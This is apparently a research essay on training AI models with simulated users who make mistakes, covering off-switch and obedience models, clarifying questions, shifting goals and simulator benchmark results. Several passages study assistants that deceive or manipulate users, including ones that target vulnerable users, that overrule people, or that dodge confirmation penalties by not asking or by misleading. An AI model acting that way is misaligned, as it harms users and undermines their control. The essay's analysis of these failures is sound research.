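Laidlaw and colleagues argue that scoring an assistant by the true goal removes the incentive to deceive. If the judge of a conversation knows the hidden goal, an assistant that fools the simulated person still gets a low score. Hiding some of a coding task's tests from the person would also give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the person has missed.

People sometimes approve of answers that miss what the user meant. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, showed people conversations between a user and an assistant, told them what the user had meant, and asked whether the final answer would have satisfied the user. People accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. In about six of those 10 cases, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted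 with the intended meaning. The numbers are small, but these people had been told the intended meaning, and a real user with a false belief would be even easier to satisfy.

A hidden goal helps only if the designer writes a good one. If a simulated drug user's goal is just to get the drug, the assistant will again learn to encourage drug use. The judge also needs to be hard to fool. GPT-4o-mini often missed the subtle manipulation in the booking conversations, although it was checking for harm in general. Detection would have been easier for a judge that was told the user wanted a festival pass, and easier still for a program that checked for the booking.

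The assistant and the principal should also receive the same score. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding an assistant only for its own building moves, because the shared score was too noisy for one of their training methods. They warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it could make the moves itself.

### When overruling pays

A more serious objection applies even when the hidden goal and the judge are both good. If simulated people are often wrong, an assistant rewarded only for results will learn to overrule them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the relevant theory. In the game, a robot is unsure of an action's value to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The person knows the action's value but may choose badly.

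Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without asking yields $6 - 4 = 2$ on average. A person who always chose correctly would allow the good actions and stop the bad ones, for an average of 6. If the person errs at rate $e$, deferring yields

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e.$$

| Person's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting alone |
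|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 45% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

Deferring earns more than acting alone only when $e$ is below 0.4. An assistant trained with people who err 45 percent of the time learns to act alone. With a real person who errs 10 percent of the time, it then earns 2 when it could have earned 5. The opposite mistake loses much less reward in this example. An assistant trained with flawless people would defer to someone who errs 45 percent of the time and earn 1.5 instead of 2. A designer who is unsure how often people err therefore has some reason to guess low.

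The threshold depends on the assistant as well as the person. If the assistant thinks the action is good with probability $p$, and $p$ is at least one half, acting alone yields $10(2p-1)$ and deferring yields $10(p-e)$. Deferring is better when

$$e < 1 - p,$$

that is, when the person errs less often than the assistant would by acting alone. An assistant that is 95 percent sure defers only to people who err less than 5 percent of the time. So the objection does not depend on simulated people being unrealistically foolish. With a confident enough assistant, a realistic error rate is enough.

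Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the limiting case, in which a robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to wait unless the person always chooses correctly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about an overly certain robot that knows the person is irrational. Overruling a person is sometimes clearly right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But an overconfident assistant will also overrule competent adults.

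A single error rate also doesn't show which kind of mistake the person makes. Someone who wrongly allows bad actions but never blocks good ones is always at least as good as no supervisor, because an assistant acting alone would have taken those bad actions anyway. Someone who wrongly blocks good actions but never allows bad ones is worth deferring to only if they block fewer than two-thirds of the good ones. Training with a simulator that matches the overall error rate but makes the wrong kind of mistake can therefore lead the assistant to defer too much or too little.

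How errors depend on the stakes also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect person as Boltzmann-rational. If such a person errs 10 percent of the time when the stakes are ±10, they err only about 1.2 percent of the time when the stakes are ±20, so an assistant trained with them learns to defer on big decisions. But higher stakes don't correct a false belief, so the programmer will be just as sure that the package is missing on the day the report is due.

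Making the assistant less sure of itself encourages it to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and more so when it has more actions to choose from.

### What obedience costs

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot should sometimes overrule a person's orders, and they also show how this can go wrong. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. The robot uses them to estimate what the person wants, and it may disobey. They prove that the best possible robot follows every order only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it eventually does better by ignoring some orders, and it can gain more the less rational the person is.

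This assumes that the robot has the right idea of what people can want. When the researchers removed some of the things the simulated person cared about from the robot's model, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Similarly, an assistant that doesn't know colleagues might depend on a package would see the programmer's refusal to upgrade it as a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations to the robot's model made it more obedient and did no lasting harm.

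Milli and colleagues also found a type of robot that is unaffected by a wrong assumption about how noisy people are. It picks the goal that makes the person's orders most likely and ignores how likely each goal was beforehand. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, changing the assumed noise level rescales the robot's estimate of the goal but doesn't change its choices.

In the example with stakes of ±10, this kind of robot would follow the person's decision whenever $e$ is below one half, because the person is then more likely to say yes to a good action than to a bad one. It would earn 5 with the person who errs 10 percent of the time and 1.5 with the one who errs 45 percent of the time, so it would lose little by not knowing the error rate. But the guarantee covers only the amount of noise, not systematic mistakes. Milli and colleagues advise erring towards obedience until robots have better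 models of people.

### Asking and explaining

The choice between obeying and overruling is partly an artefact of a game in which the assistant can say so little. Real assistants can ask questions, and the value of a question is how much the answer should improve the result. If $G$ is how well the final action serves the person and $c$ is the cost of asking, a question is worthwhile when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[G(a) \mid \text{answer}]\Big] - c \;>\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[G(a)].$$

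Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant, REVOIR, around this rule. A language model lists several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. It predicts how the user would answer a question under each meaning and estimates how good its reply would be afterwards. REVOIR penalizes questions that make the user read or write too much. It can also compare asking now with giving an answer and letting the user correct it.

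REVOIR was tested on ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions. With the small Llama-3.1-8B model, answering immediately scored 0.49 out of 1 for correctness. When REVOIR had a generous allowance for reading and writing, it asked an average of 5.6 questions and scored 0.55. When the user could correct a wrong answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections on average, and scored 0.56.

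In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of the preferences of users unlike those in its examples. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied about 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. General reasoning was not a substitute for REVOIR, as GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when the researchers had it reason for longer without the method.

These simulated users always knew what they meant. The researchers did test inattentive users, who sometimes gave replies like "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR performed well. But those replies were only unhelpful, whereas the programmer would confidently give a wrong answer. A value-of-information rule can also lead the assistant to check the machine, if that is one of its options.

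Asking is also not the same as deferring. Suppose the assistant asks the person who errs 45 percent of the time whether to go ahead, and the person says no. The probability that the action is good is then

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.45}{0.6 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.55} \approx 0.55,$$

so an assistant that cares only about the result goes ahead anyway. Foreseeing this, it would not bother to ask.

Explaining changes the calculation more, because it can improve the person's decision. Suppose that showing the person the relevant evidence reduces the reward by 0.5 and lowers their error rate from 45 to 10 percent. Explaining and then deferring yields $5 - 0.5 = 4.5$, much more than acting alone. Now suppose the assistant meets the real person, who errs 10 percent of the time, and an explanation lowers this to 5 percent. The result is $5.5 - 0.5 = 5$, the same as deferring without explaining, so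 training with the wrong error rate no longer reduces the assistant's reward.

If explanations never change the simulated programmer's mind, they are wasted effort, and the assistant goes back to overruling the programmer. A reward based only on the hidden goal also gives as much credit for a lie that leads the programmer to the right decision as for an honest explanation, so the judge has to check that what the assistant said was true.

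### Learning how reliable each person is

If every simulated person has the same error rate, the assistant may learn to treat everyone alike. Suppose instead that half of them err 10 percent of the time and half err 45 percent of the time. An assistant that cannot tell the two groups apart faces an average error rate of 27.5 percent. Deferring to everyone earns an average reward of 3.25, so it learns to defer by default. An assistant that could tell them apart perfectly would defer to the first group and overrule the second, but this would raise the average reward only to 3.5.

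The assistant should also need a lot of evidence before it overrules anyone. In this mixture, overruling increases the expected reward only when the odds that the person is one of the unreliable people exceed 6 to 1. One clear mistake raises those odds from even to 4.5 to 1, which is not enough. Two in a row raise them to about 20 to 1, but three correct decisions after that bring them back below 5 to 1.

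The weak point is identifying a "clear mistake". In training, the program can reveal afterwards which decisions were wrong, but in use the assistant may see only that the person disagreed with it, and either could be wrong. Milli and colleagues suggest a partial check. Their robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their test, and compares the orders with its own model of what people want. If the model often cannot explain the person's first order, the robot takes this as a sign that the model is missing something and keeps obeying. In simulations, this recovered much of what an incomplete model would otherwise have lost.

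A person's reliability also varies by subject. The programmer may be wrong about environments but right about who uses the shared package. A good simulator would vary mistakes in the same way, so that the assistant does not learn to stop deferring to someone on every subject after one error about Python.

Estimating people's reliability is risky when approval is the reward, because the assistant can use those estimates to exploit people. Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to pick out the vulnerable 2 percent of users and manipulate them.

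### Rewarding respect for a confirmed instruction

People may also want the final say for its own sake. A patient may refuse a treatment that would probably help, and most people would object to a doctor who gave it anyway. A reward based only on results doesn't account for this objection, so the designer has to add a term that does. The simplest is a penalty for acting against an instruction that the person has confirmed after seeing the relevant facts.

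In the running example, the person who errs 45 percent of the time says no in 49 percent of cases. An assistant that always goes ahead would incur the penalty $\lambda$ each time the person says no, so its reward would be $2 - 0.49\lambda$ on average. Deferring yields 1.5, so any penalty above about 1.02 makes the assistant defer. That penalty is modest when the stakes are ±10, and deferring worsens the person's results by only 0.5 per decision.

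But a fixed penalty has less effect as the assistant grows more confident. If the assistant is 95 percent sure that an action is good, acting alone yields 9 and deferring to the same person yields 5. The penalty now has to exceed about 8.8. If a designer wants confirmed instructions to hold however confident the assistant is, a firm rule would work better than a penalty that enough confidence can outweigh. The rule would still need exceptions, such as the toddler in the car.

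The definition of a confirmed instruction also needs care. If the penalty applies only after confirmation, the assistant can avoid it by never asking. It could also get the confirmation it wants by describing the choice misleadingly. A workable version would require confirmation before any action that is hard to undo, and would count the confirmation only if the assistant had described the action accurately. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind, so it is unclear how well it would work in training.

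### When the goal itself changes

All of this assumes one fixed hidden goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. She later asks it to forget that and order fast food. Both instructions are clear, but a rule about respecting confirmed instructions does not determine which one to follow.

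In their model, the person's goal at step $t$ is $\theta_t$, and the next goal can depend on what the assistant does:

$$s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The same action can be good by one goal and bad by another, so the designer has to decide whose judgement counts. In one example, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob at first values seeing this material at −100, but once converted, he values each further viewing at +100. If the assistant scores each step by Bob's goal at that moment, three steps add up to +100, and the best policy is to convert him.

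Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules and find a serious fault in each. These five are the most relevant to a simulated principal.

| Goal used for scoring | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The goal at the start | Can hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| The goal at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The goal at the end | Rewards this even more, because earlier objections no longer count |
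| The goals they would have had without the assistant | Gives no credit for helping people improve on those goals |
| Every goal they might come to have, with none left worse off than if the assistant did nothing | Often allows nothing at all |

Scoring by the goal at the start does not even guarantee that the assistant won't interfere with the person's goals. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his present ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one even though he dislikes it.

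A simulator makes part of this easier because the designer controls why the simulated person changes their mind. If the simulated programmer does so on a preset schedule, regardless of what the assistant does, the simulator can score earlier actions by the old goal and later ones by the new goal. The assistant then gains nothing by trying to cause the change. This is a version of scoring the assistant by the goals people would have had without it, which is normally hard because nobody can observe those goals, but in a simulator the designer specifies them.

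The designer has to keep beliefs separate from goals, however. Carroll and colleagues count preferences, beliefs and emotions as part of what changes in a person. By that definition, an assistant that corrects the programmer's false belief is influencing the programmer, and a rule against all influence would forbid it. For a simulator built around mistakes, it makes more sense to let the assistant change beliefs, but only with accurate evidence, and to give it no reward for changing what the person wants. Correcting a belief will sometimes change a goal too. For example, someone who learns how a drug works may stop wanting it.

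Incompatible wishes need another approach because the conflict between them doesn't resolve with time. In the programmer's case, upgrading the shared package might score +6 on the wish for a new feature and −8 on the wish to keep the colleague's program working. Using the new version in a separate environment might score +5 and 0. The last rule in the table, from Carroll and colleagues, rejects the upgrade because it scores worse than doing nothing on one of the wishes, and accepts the separate environment.

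If a separate environment were impossible, an assistant following the same rule would not upgrade the package, even if the programmer would accept a small inconvenience to the colleague to get the feature. The designer could instead give each wish a weight, but the weights would reflect the designer's opinion about what the programmer should care about. Alternatively, the designer could reward the assistant for describing the conflict accurately and then doing what the programmer chooses. This lets the programmer decide between their own wishes, and it works as long as they understand what the upgrade would break.

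## Testing whether the mistakes helped

Even if a designer chooses plausible mistakes, gives them realistic rates and pairs them with a sound reward, the assistant may turn out no better. To find out, the designer has to compare assistants trained with different simulated principals. There are four main ways to do this, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
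|---|---|---|
| Score with the training partner | The assistant learned something | Tricks that work only with that partner |
| Cross-simulator test | The skill carries over to simulated principals the assistant did not meet in training | Faults that all the simulators share |
| Benchmark from real conversations | The assistant replies well to things people really wrote | Anything that depends on how a person reacts to the assistant |
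| Study with people | People get better results, or prefer the assistant | Rare mistakes, other kinds of task, and errors the participants don't notice |

### The same assistants on all four tests

Suh and colleagues put one set of assistants through all four. The assistants started from the same small language model, with the same judges and training algorithm, so they differed only in the simulated user they practised with.

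Three of these users were role-played. The first invented every message. The second took its opening message from a real WildChat user and invented the rest. The third did the same, but played a character chosen for each conversation, such as someone in a hurry or a careless typist. The fourth user was a simulator fine-tuned on the messages of real WildChat users, and it also started from a real opening message. Each assistant was trained on roughly 100,000 conversations.

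The table shows the judges' average marks out of 100. Each column is an assistant, named after its training partner, and each row is a simulated user in the test. None of the assistants had trained with the user in the last row, which was trained on later chats with newer models.

| User in the test | Untrained | All invented | Real opening | Characters | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All invented | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
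| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Characters | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Training with the all-invented user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, to within 0.2 of the best assistant in that row. With the unfamiliar user in the last row, the same assistant scored almost 10 points below the best, a gap that a developer would miss by testing only with the training partner. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest in every row, including the three with role-played users it had not trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry when they swapped partners in the house-building game.

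When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with it increased its lead over the real-opening assistant with each turn. The gap between the two assistants stayed flat with the real-opening user, probably because that user's tidy, cooperative follow-ups never became harder to answer.

The assistants ranked in the same order on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations kept out of training. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three new judges check it against about 11 requirements written for that conversation. The untrained assistant met 51.1 percent of the requirements. The three assistants trained with role-played users met 53.6, 56.6 and 57.7 percent, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 61.5 percent. Suh and colleagues repeated the training with an even smaller starting model and got the same order.

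WildBench fixes the conversation up to the last reply, so an assistant cannot gain anything by asking a good question earlier. This is a serious limitation for studying mistakes, since questions are one of the main ways to catch them. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user, by having it write single replies to real conversations. It met 61.0 percent of the requirements, nearly as many as the best assistant. It fell behind only when a simulated user could respond, by 0.9 to 2.2 marks.

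For the last test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person worked with two unlabelled assistants side by side for at least five turns. At each turn they chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Every pair of assistants had at least 90 participants and 450 choices.

| Assistant | Compared with | Choices won | 95% interval |
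|---|---|---|---|
| All invented | Untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Fine-tuned | Untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Fine-tuned | All invented | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

The assistant that had gained 20 marks with its own partner, and about 12 with the two fine-tuned simulators, won almost exactly half the time against the model it started from. The interval is consistent with a small improvement, but not with one close to what the simulators suggested. The cross-simulator test correctly predicted which assistant people would prefer, but badly overstated how much the weaker one had improved. One likely reason is that the test used the same judges that had supplied the training reward, so an assistant that has learned what those judges score highly will keep that advantage whoever it talks to.

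The study with people also has limits. All the tasks were writing tasks. On WildBench, one of the largest differences was also in creative writing (12.9 points), and there was no significant difference in maths or coding, so there is little reason to expect the same 58 percent from programmers. Participants answered questions about their audience and similar matters before they started, which may have cleared up some misstated goals before any assistant received them. The study also measured a form of approval, because participants chose the reply they liked, and someone with a false belief could easily choose the worse one.

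### The losing simulator also made mistakes

The all-invented user was also told to make mistakes, so these results don't show that simulated users who make mistakes work better than those who don't. Its prompt has a section headed "Occasionally Make Mistakes", which tells the model to misspell words, get dates wrong, give false information and ask unclear questions. Other lines tell it to start with vague or incomplete requests, and suggest that a user who knows little about a task might miss the assistant's errors.

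The real-opening user had the same instructions. The user with characters had them only in conversations where it drew the default character, because each of the other characters had its own guidelines. The two simulators whose assistants did worst were therefore the ones told most consistently to make mistakes. This rules out the simple reading, but it doesn't show that mistakes do harm, since the simulators differed in other ways too.

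A model told to make mistakes may also make different ones than people do. Suh and colleagues compared the simulators with real users on several measures, and the fine-tuned one was closer to people even in how often it misspelled words. It was much closer in when it ended conversations, which the role-played users almost never did. It also resembled people more in message length, punctuation and sentiment, and it tended to hold back information. Any of these differences could have improved the assistant trained with it.

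Switching to real opening messages accounted for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the all-invented and fine-tuned assistants on WildBench. The study with people cannot separate the effect of the openings from that of the follow-ups, because it left out both assistants that had practised with real openings and role-played follow-ups.

Learning from real users seems to matter beyond that. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the assistants trained with them met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 percent of the WildBench requirements, respectively. Larger and newer role-playing models brought no significant gain, though they should have if general ability made a good simulated user.

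Another reason this experiment provides little evidence about false beliefs is that its hidden goals are a model's summaries of real conversations. If the user never noticed a mistake, the goal includes it, and the judges reward the assistant for going along with it. The messages can therefore contain mistakes that the assistant gets no reward for catching.

### Training with difficult behaviour

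*MIMESIS* comes closer to testing mistakes, because its simulator learned to show 13 kinds of difficult behaviour on request. Three are clearly mistakes: contradicting an earlier statement, relying on a false premise, and leaving out information and then blaming the assistant for not guessing it. Most of the rest concern manner or changes of plan, such as impatience, insults or adding requirements late.

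The simulator was trained on these behaviours in customer-service scenarios with recorded facts. A false premise had to contradict one of those facts, and withheld information had to be something the customer knew. A third of the scenarios included none of these behaviours, so the simulator also learned to act like an ordinary customer.

The first reason to build such a simulator is that the usual ones are easier to serve than real people. *MIMESIS* reports that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6 percent of τ-bench tasks with real users, but between 82.4 and 84.4 percent when three leading models played the user. When small models that hadn't been trained to act as users played the role, the completion rate was about 15 points lower than with real users.

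The first of these gaps may be exaggerated. Zhou and colleagues had reported the same 63.6 percent for real people working with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If the human figure comes from those conversations, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than easier customers. Zhou and colleagues found a gap of at most 14 points when GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. The new simulator still came much closer to people by either standard. Its results differed from human results by an average of 6.9 points across levels of task difficulty, compared with 18.8 to 20.8 for the three leading models.

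The researchers then trained one small agent with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and another with the new simulator. They tested both agents with nine other simulated users in eight environments, three of which the agents had not seen in training. The agent trained with the new simulator scored higher with all nine users, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10 for the other agent.

This result is consistent but uneven. Averaged over the nine users, the score in the FunctionGym environment rose from 6.3 to 20.5. In the environment based on τ-bench, where a misinformed customer would matter most, it rose only from 14.1 to 15.6. In another environment, TurtleGym, the new agent did worse with six of the nine users.

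None of the trained agents talked with a real person. Testing them with a panel of nine language models covers a broad range of simulators, but the models may share faults, as *MIMESIS* warns. One of the nine, Claude Opus 5, also refused to play its part in an environment about persuasion, on all 672 turns the researchers examined. The program scored every such conversation as zero, however well the agent had argued.

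The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the mistakes, because the new simulator had learned from 21.2 million examples of human messages and from people's private notes about their conversations as well. The researchers made a second version without the training in difficult behaviour. It scored 73.9 on an index of similarity to real τ-bench customers, while the full version scored 80.2. But they compared the two versions only as simulators. Training an agent with each would have been a fairly direct test of whether the difficult behaviour helps.

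One of their examples is a reason to run that test rather than assume the answer. A real participant, playing a private person who wants a cheaper lamp, asked why the shop needed a name and ZIP code and then supplied both. Given the same instructions, the 9-billion-parameter version of the simulator refused for several turns and then asked for a transfer. Designers get the same exaggeration from written directives, but this model was trained specifically to behave like a person. An agent that practises with such simulated customers may learn to give up on real ones who only want to know why the shop needs their details.

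*MIMESIS* also mentions a related result from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra and colleagues, 2026). Chopra and colleagues searched for human-like behaviours that still allow the task to succeed, and training on the resulting conversations made agents more robust. Like the 13 behaviours, this result supports practising with less cooperative users in general, but it doesn't show that false beliefs or contradictions are the useful part.

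### Results that point the other way

Some of the best evidence from real people comes from assistants trained with quite unrealistic simulated users. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions before writing a description for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and turned the rest into a short request. The simulated user answered questions from the full description but volunteered nothing. The reward was the share of hidden details included in the assistant's final description.

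One assistant practised with a patient user who answered every question. Another practised with an impatient user who could stop at any point and answered about two-thirds of the questions on average. One would expect the second assistant to learn to ask its most valuable questions first and do better with people in a hurry. The table gives the share of hidden details the assistants recovered in the test.

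| Simulated user in the test | Number of questions | Untrained | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | One per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Impatient | One per hidden detail | n/a | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Impatient | Assistant decides | n/a | 61.9% | 57.7% |

Training with the more realistic simulated user gave no advantage, even in the conditions it was meant for. The differences are only a few points over 78 images, which is too little evidence to conclude that impatience did harm.

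At least two explanations for this result don't count against realism in general. The impatient user answered fewer questions, so the assistant had less to learn from in each conversation. The impatience was also crude, because the simulated user stopped at a random point regardless of how good the questions were. Real participants stopped sooner with the assistant that asked better questions, presumably because they felt they had said what mattered. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest making simulated patience depend on how much important information is still missing.

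Seventy-six people each tried to recreate six photographs, three with the assistant trained with the patient simulated user and three with the untrained one. The final images and descriptions were closer to the originals with the trained assistant. People answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9 and finished about a minute and a half sooner, although the questions were longer. Training therefore helped real people even though the simulated user never lost patience, forgot anything or gave a false answer.

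The participants could look at the photograph the whole time, so they had little opportunity to form a false belief about what they wanted. They could only leave things out, and training provided plenty of practice with that because every simulated request was incomplete. I would count this study as evidence against modelling impatience crudely. I would also count it as support for practising with misstated goals, but only mild support, because nobody trained an assistant on complete requests for comparison.

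The all-invented user in Suh and colleagues' experiment has produced better results elsewhere. Its prompt, including the section on mistakes, comes from Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, which trained an assistant with simulated users and tested it with 201 people writing documents. *CollabLLM* compared this assistant with one trained on single replies and another prompted to ask clarifying questions. People using the assistant trained with simulated users rated their documents 0.12 points higher and the interaction 0.14 points higher, and finished 129 seconds sooner, than people using whichever of the other two did better on each measure.

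These gains are modest, but they suggest that role-played users can teach an assistant something of value to people. The way *CollabLLM* assigns credit may explain part of the difference. It simulates several possible continuations after each reply and averages their scores, whereas Suh and colleagues gave one score to each whole conversation. If so, a better reward might make up for some of what a simulator lacks.

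Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, also got reasonably good results with a simulated user who is vague but never wrong. They trained a model to direct a household robot. In one group of tasks, the simulated user, who has access to everything the robot has seen, gives an ambiguous order and clarifies it when asked. Success on these tasks rose from 36.9 percent before reinforcement learning to 56.9 percent after. On a physical robot, the model succeeded in 55.0 percent of such tasks.

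The close match between 56.9 and 55.0 percent is less informative than it looks, because the second figure works out at 11 successes in 20 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be from 34 to 74 percent. The rooms and the motor control also differed in the trials, which mainly tested the move from simulated homes to real ones. Mi and colleagues point out that real users may add new goals partway through a task or hint at what they want, which their simulated user never does.

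Researchers on dialogue systems got similarly mixed results twenty years ago. In 2005, Schatzmann and colleagues found that strategies trained on the crudest simulated user performed poorly with a better one. In 2007, Ai, Tetreault and Litman found in *Comparing User Simulation Models for Dialog Strategy Learning* that when training data were scarce, a simulated user that behaved randomly within limits worked as well as a more realistic one, or better. A random user leads the system into more situations, and with little data that may help more than realism. An assistant trained with simulated users who make mistakes could improve for the same reason, without learning anything about how people err.

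### An experiment that would isolate the mistakes

None of these studies trained assistants both with and without the mistakes and then had people use them. An experiment that did so would need one simulator in which misstated goals, contradictions and false beliefs can each be turned on or off, giving eight versions. All eight should use the same hidden goals, the same model for the wording and the same reward for reaching the goal. The assistants should also learn from the same number of answered questions, to avoid the problem with the impatient user.

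A ninth version could add the same mistakes to requests at random, to test whether variety alone produces the benefit. If it does, designers could skip measuring real mistakes.

The participants need tasks where they can make mistakes without being told to. For example, researchers could give each participant a computer with a script that stops with a ModuleNotFoundError and ask them to get it working with the assistant's help. On some computers the package would be missing, and on others the script would be using the wrong environment. The researchers would know which requests were right, while the participants would rely on their own beliefs about what caused the error.

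A single success rate would not be enough. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are right. An assistant that always obeys succeeds 80 times. Another catches 15 of the 20 mistaken requests but overrules 10 of the 80 sound ones, so it succeeds 85 times. By success rate the second assistant is better, yet it has wrongly overruled 10 people who knew what they needed. The experiment should therefore count four things separately:

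- successful tasks
- sound instructions that the assistant overruled
- mistaken instructions that it followed
- questions that it had no need to ask

The number of participants depends on how small a difference matters. If people choose between two assistants and the better one truly wins a share $p$ of comparisons, the number of independent comparisons needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

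This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 58% | about 300 |
| 60% | about 190 |

One person's choices are not independent, because someone who likes an assistant's style will probably choose it again. If each person makes $m$ choices and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the study needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many choices as it would if they were all independent. With five choices each and a correlation of 0.2, that is 1.8 times as many. Detecting a 55 percent win rate then takes about 1,400 choices from 280 people, nearly as many people as Suh and colleagues had for all three of their comparisons.

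Using ordinary tasks would make the experiment much larger. Suppose people make mistakes in one task in five, and the better assistant wins 60 percent of those tasks and half of the rest. Its overall win rate is then only 52 percent, and detecting that advantage takes about 4,900 comparisons. With tasks that reliably provoke mistakes, about 190 would be enough. The study still needs tasks where people are right, to measure how often each assistant wrongly overrules them. If one assistant overrules 2 percent of sound instructions and another overrules 5 percent, detecting the difference takes about 590 sound instructions per assistant.

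Choosing between assistants also has the weakness of any approval measure. Checking whether the script runs avoids this but requires more participants. Telling a 65 percent success rate from 60 percent takes about 1,470 participants per group, or 2,940 in all, with each person working on one task. Across the eight versions, each switch is on for half the participants and off for the other half, so the same 2,940 people can test all three mistakes.

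Training also takes a lot of computing time. Two runs with the same simulator can produce different assistants by chance, so each version of the simulator needs several runs. One run took Suh and colleagues about 600 hours of GPU time. Three runs of each of the eight versions would take 14,400 hours, more than the 11,000 hours their whole project took. Researchers could start by comparing a simulator with all three mistakes switched off and one with all three switched on, which would take only 3,600 hours for three runs of each. If the two sets of assistants differed, the researchers could then test the mistakes separately.
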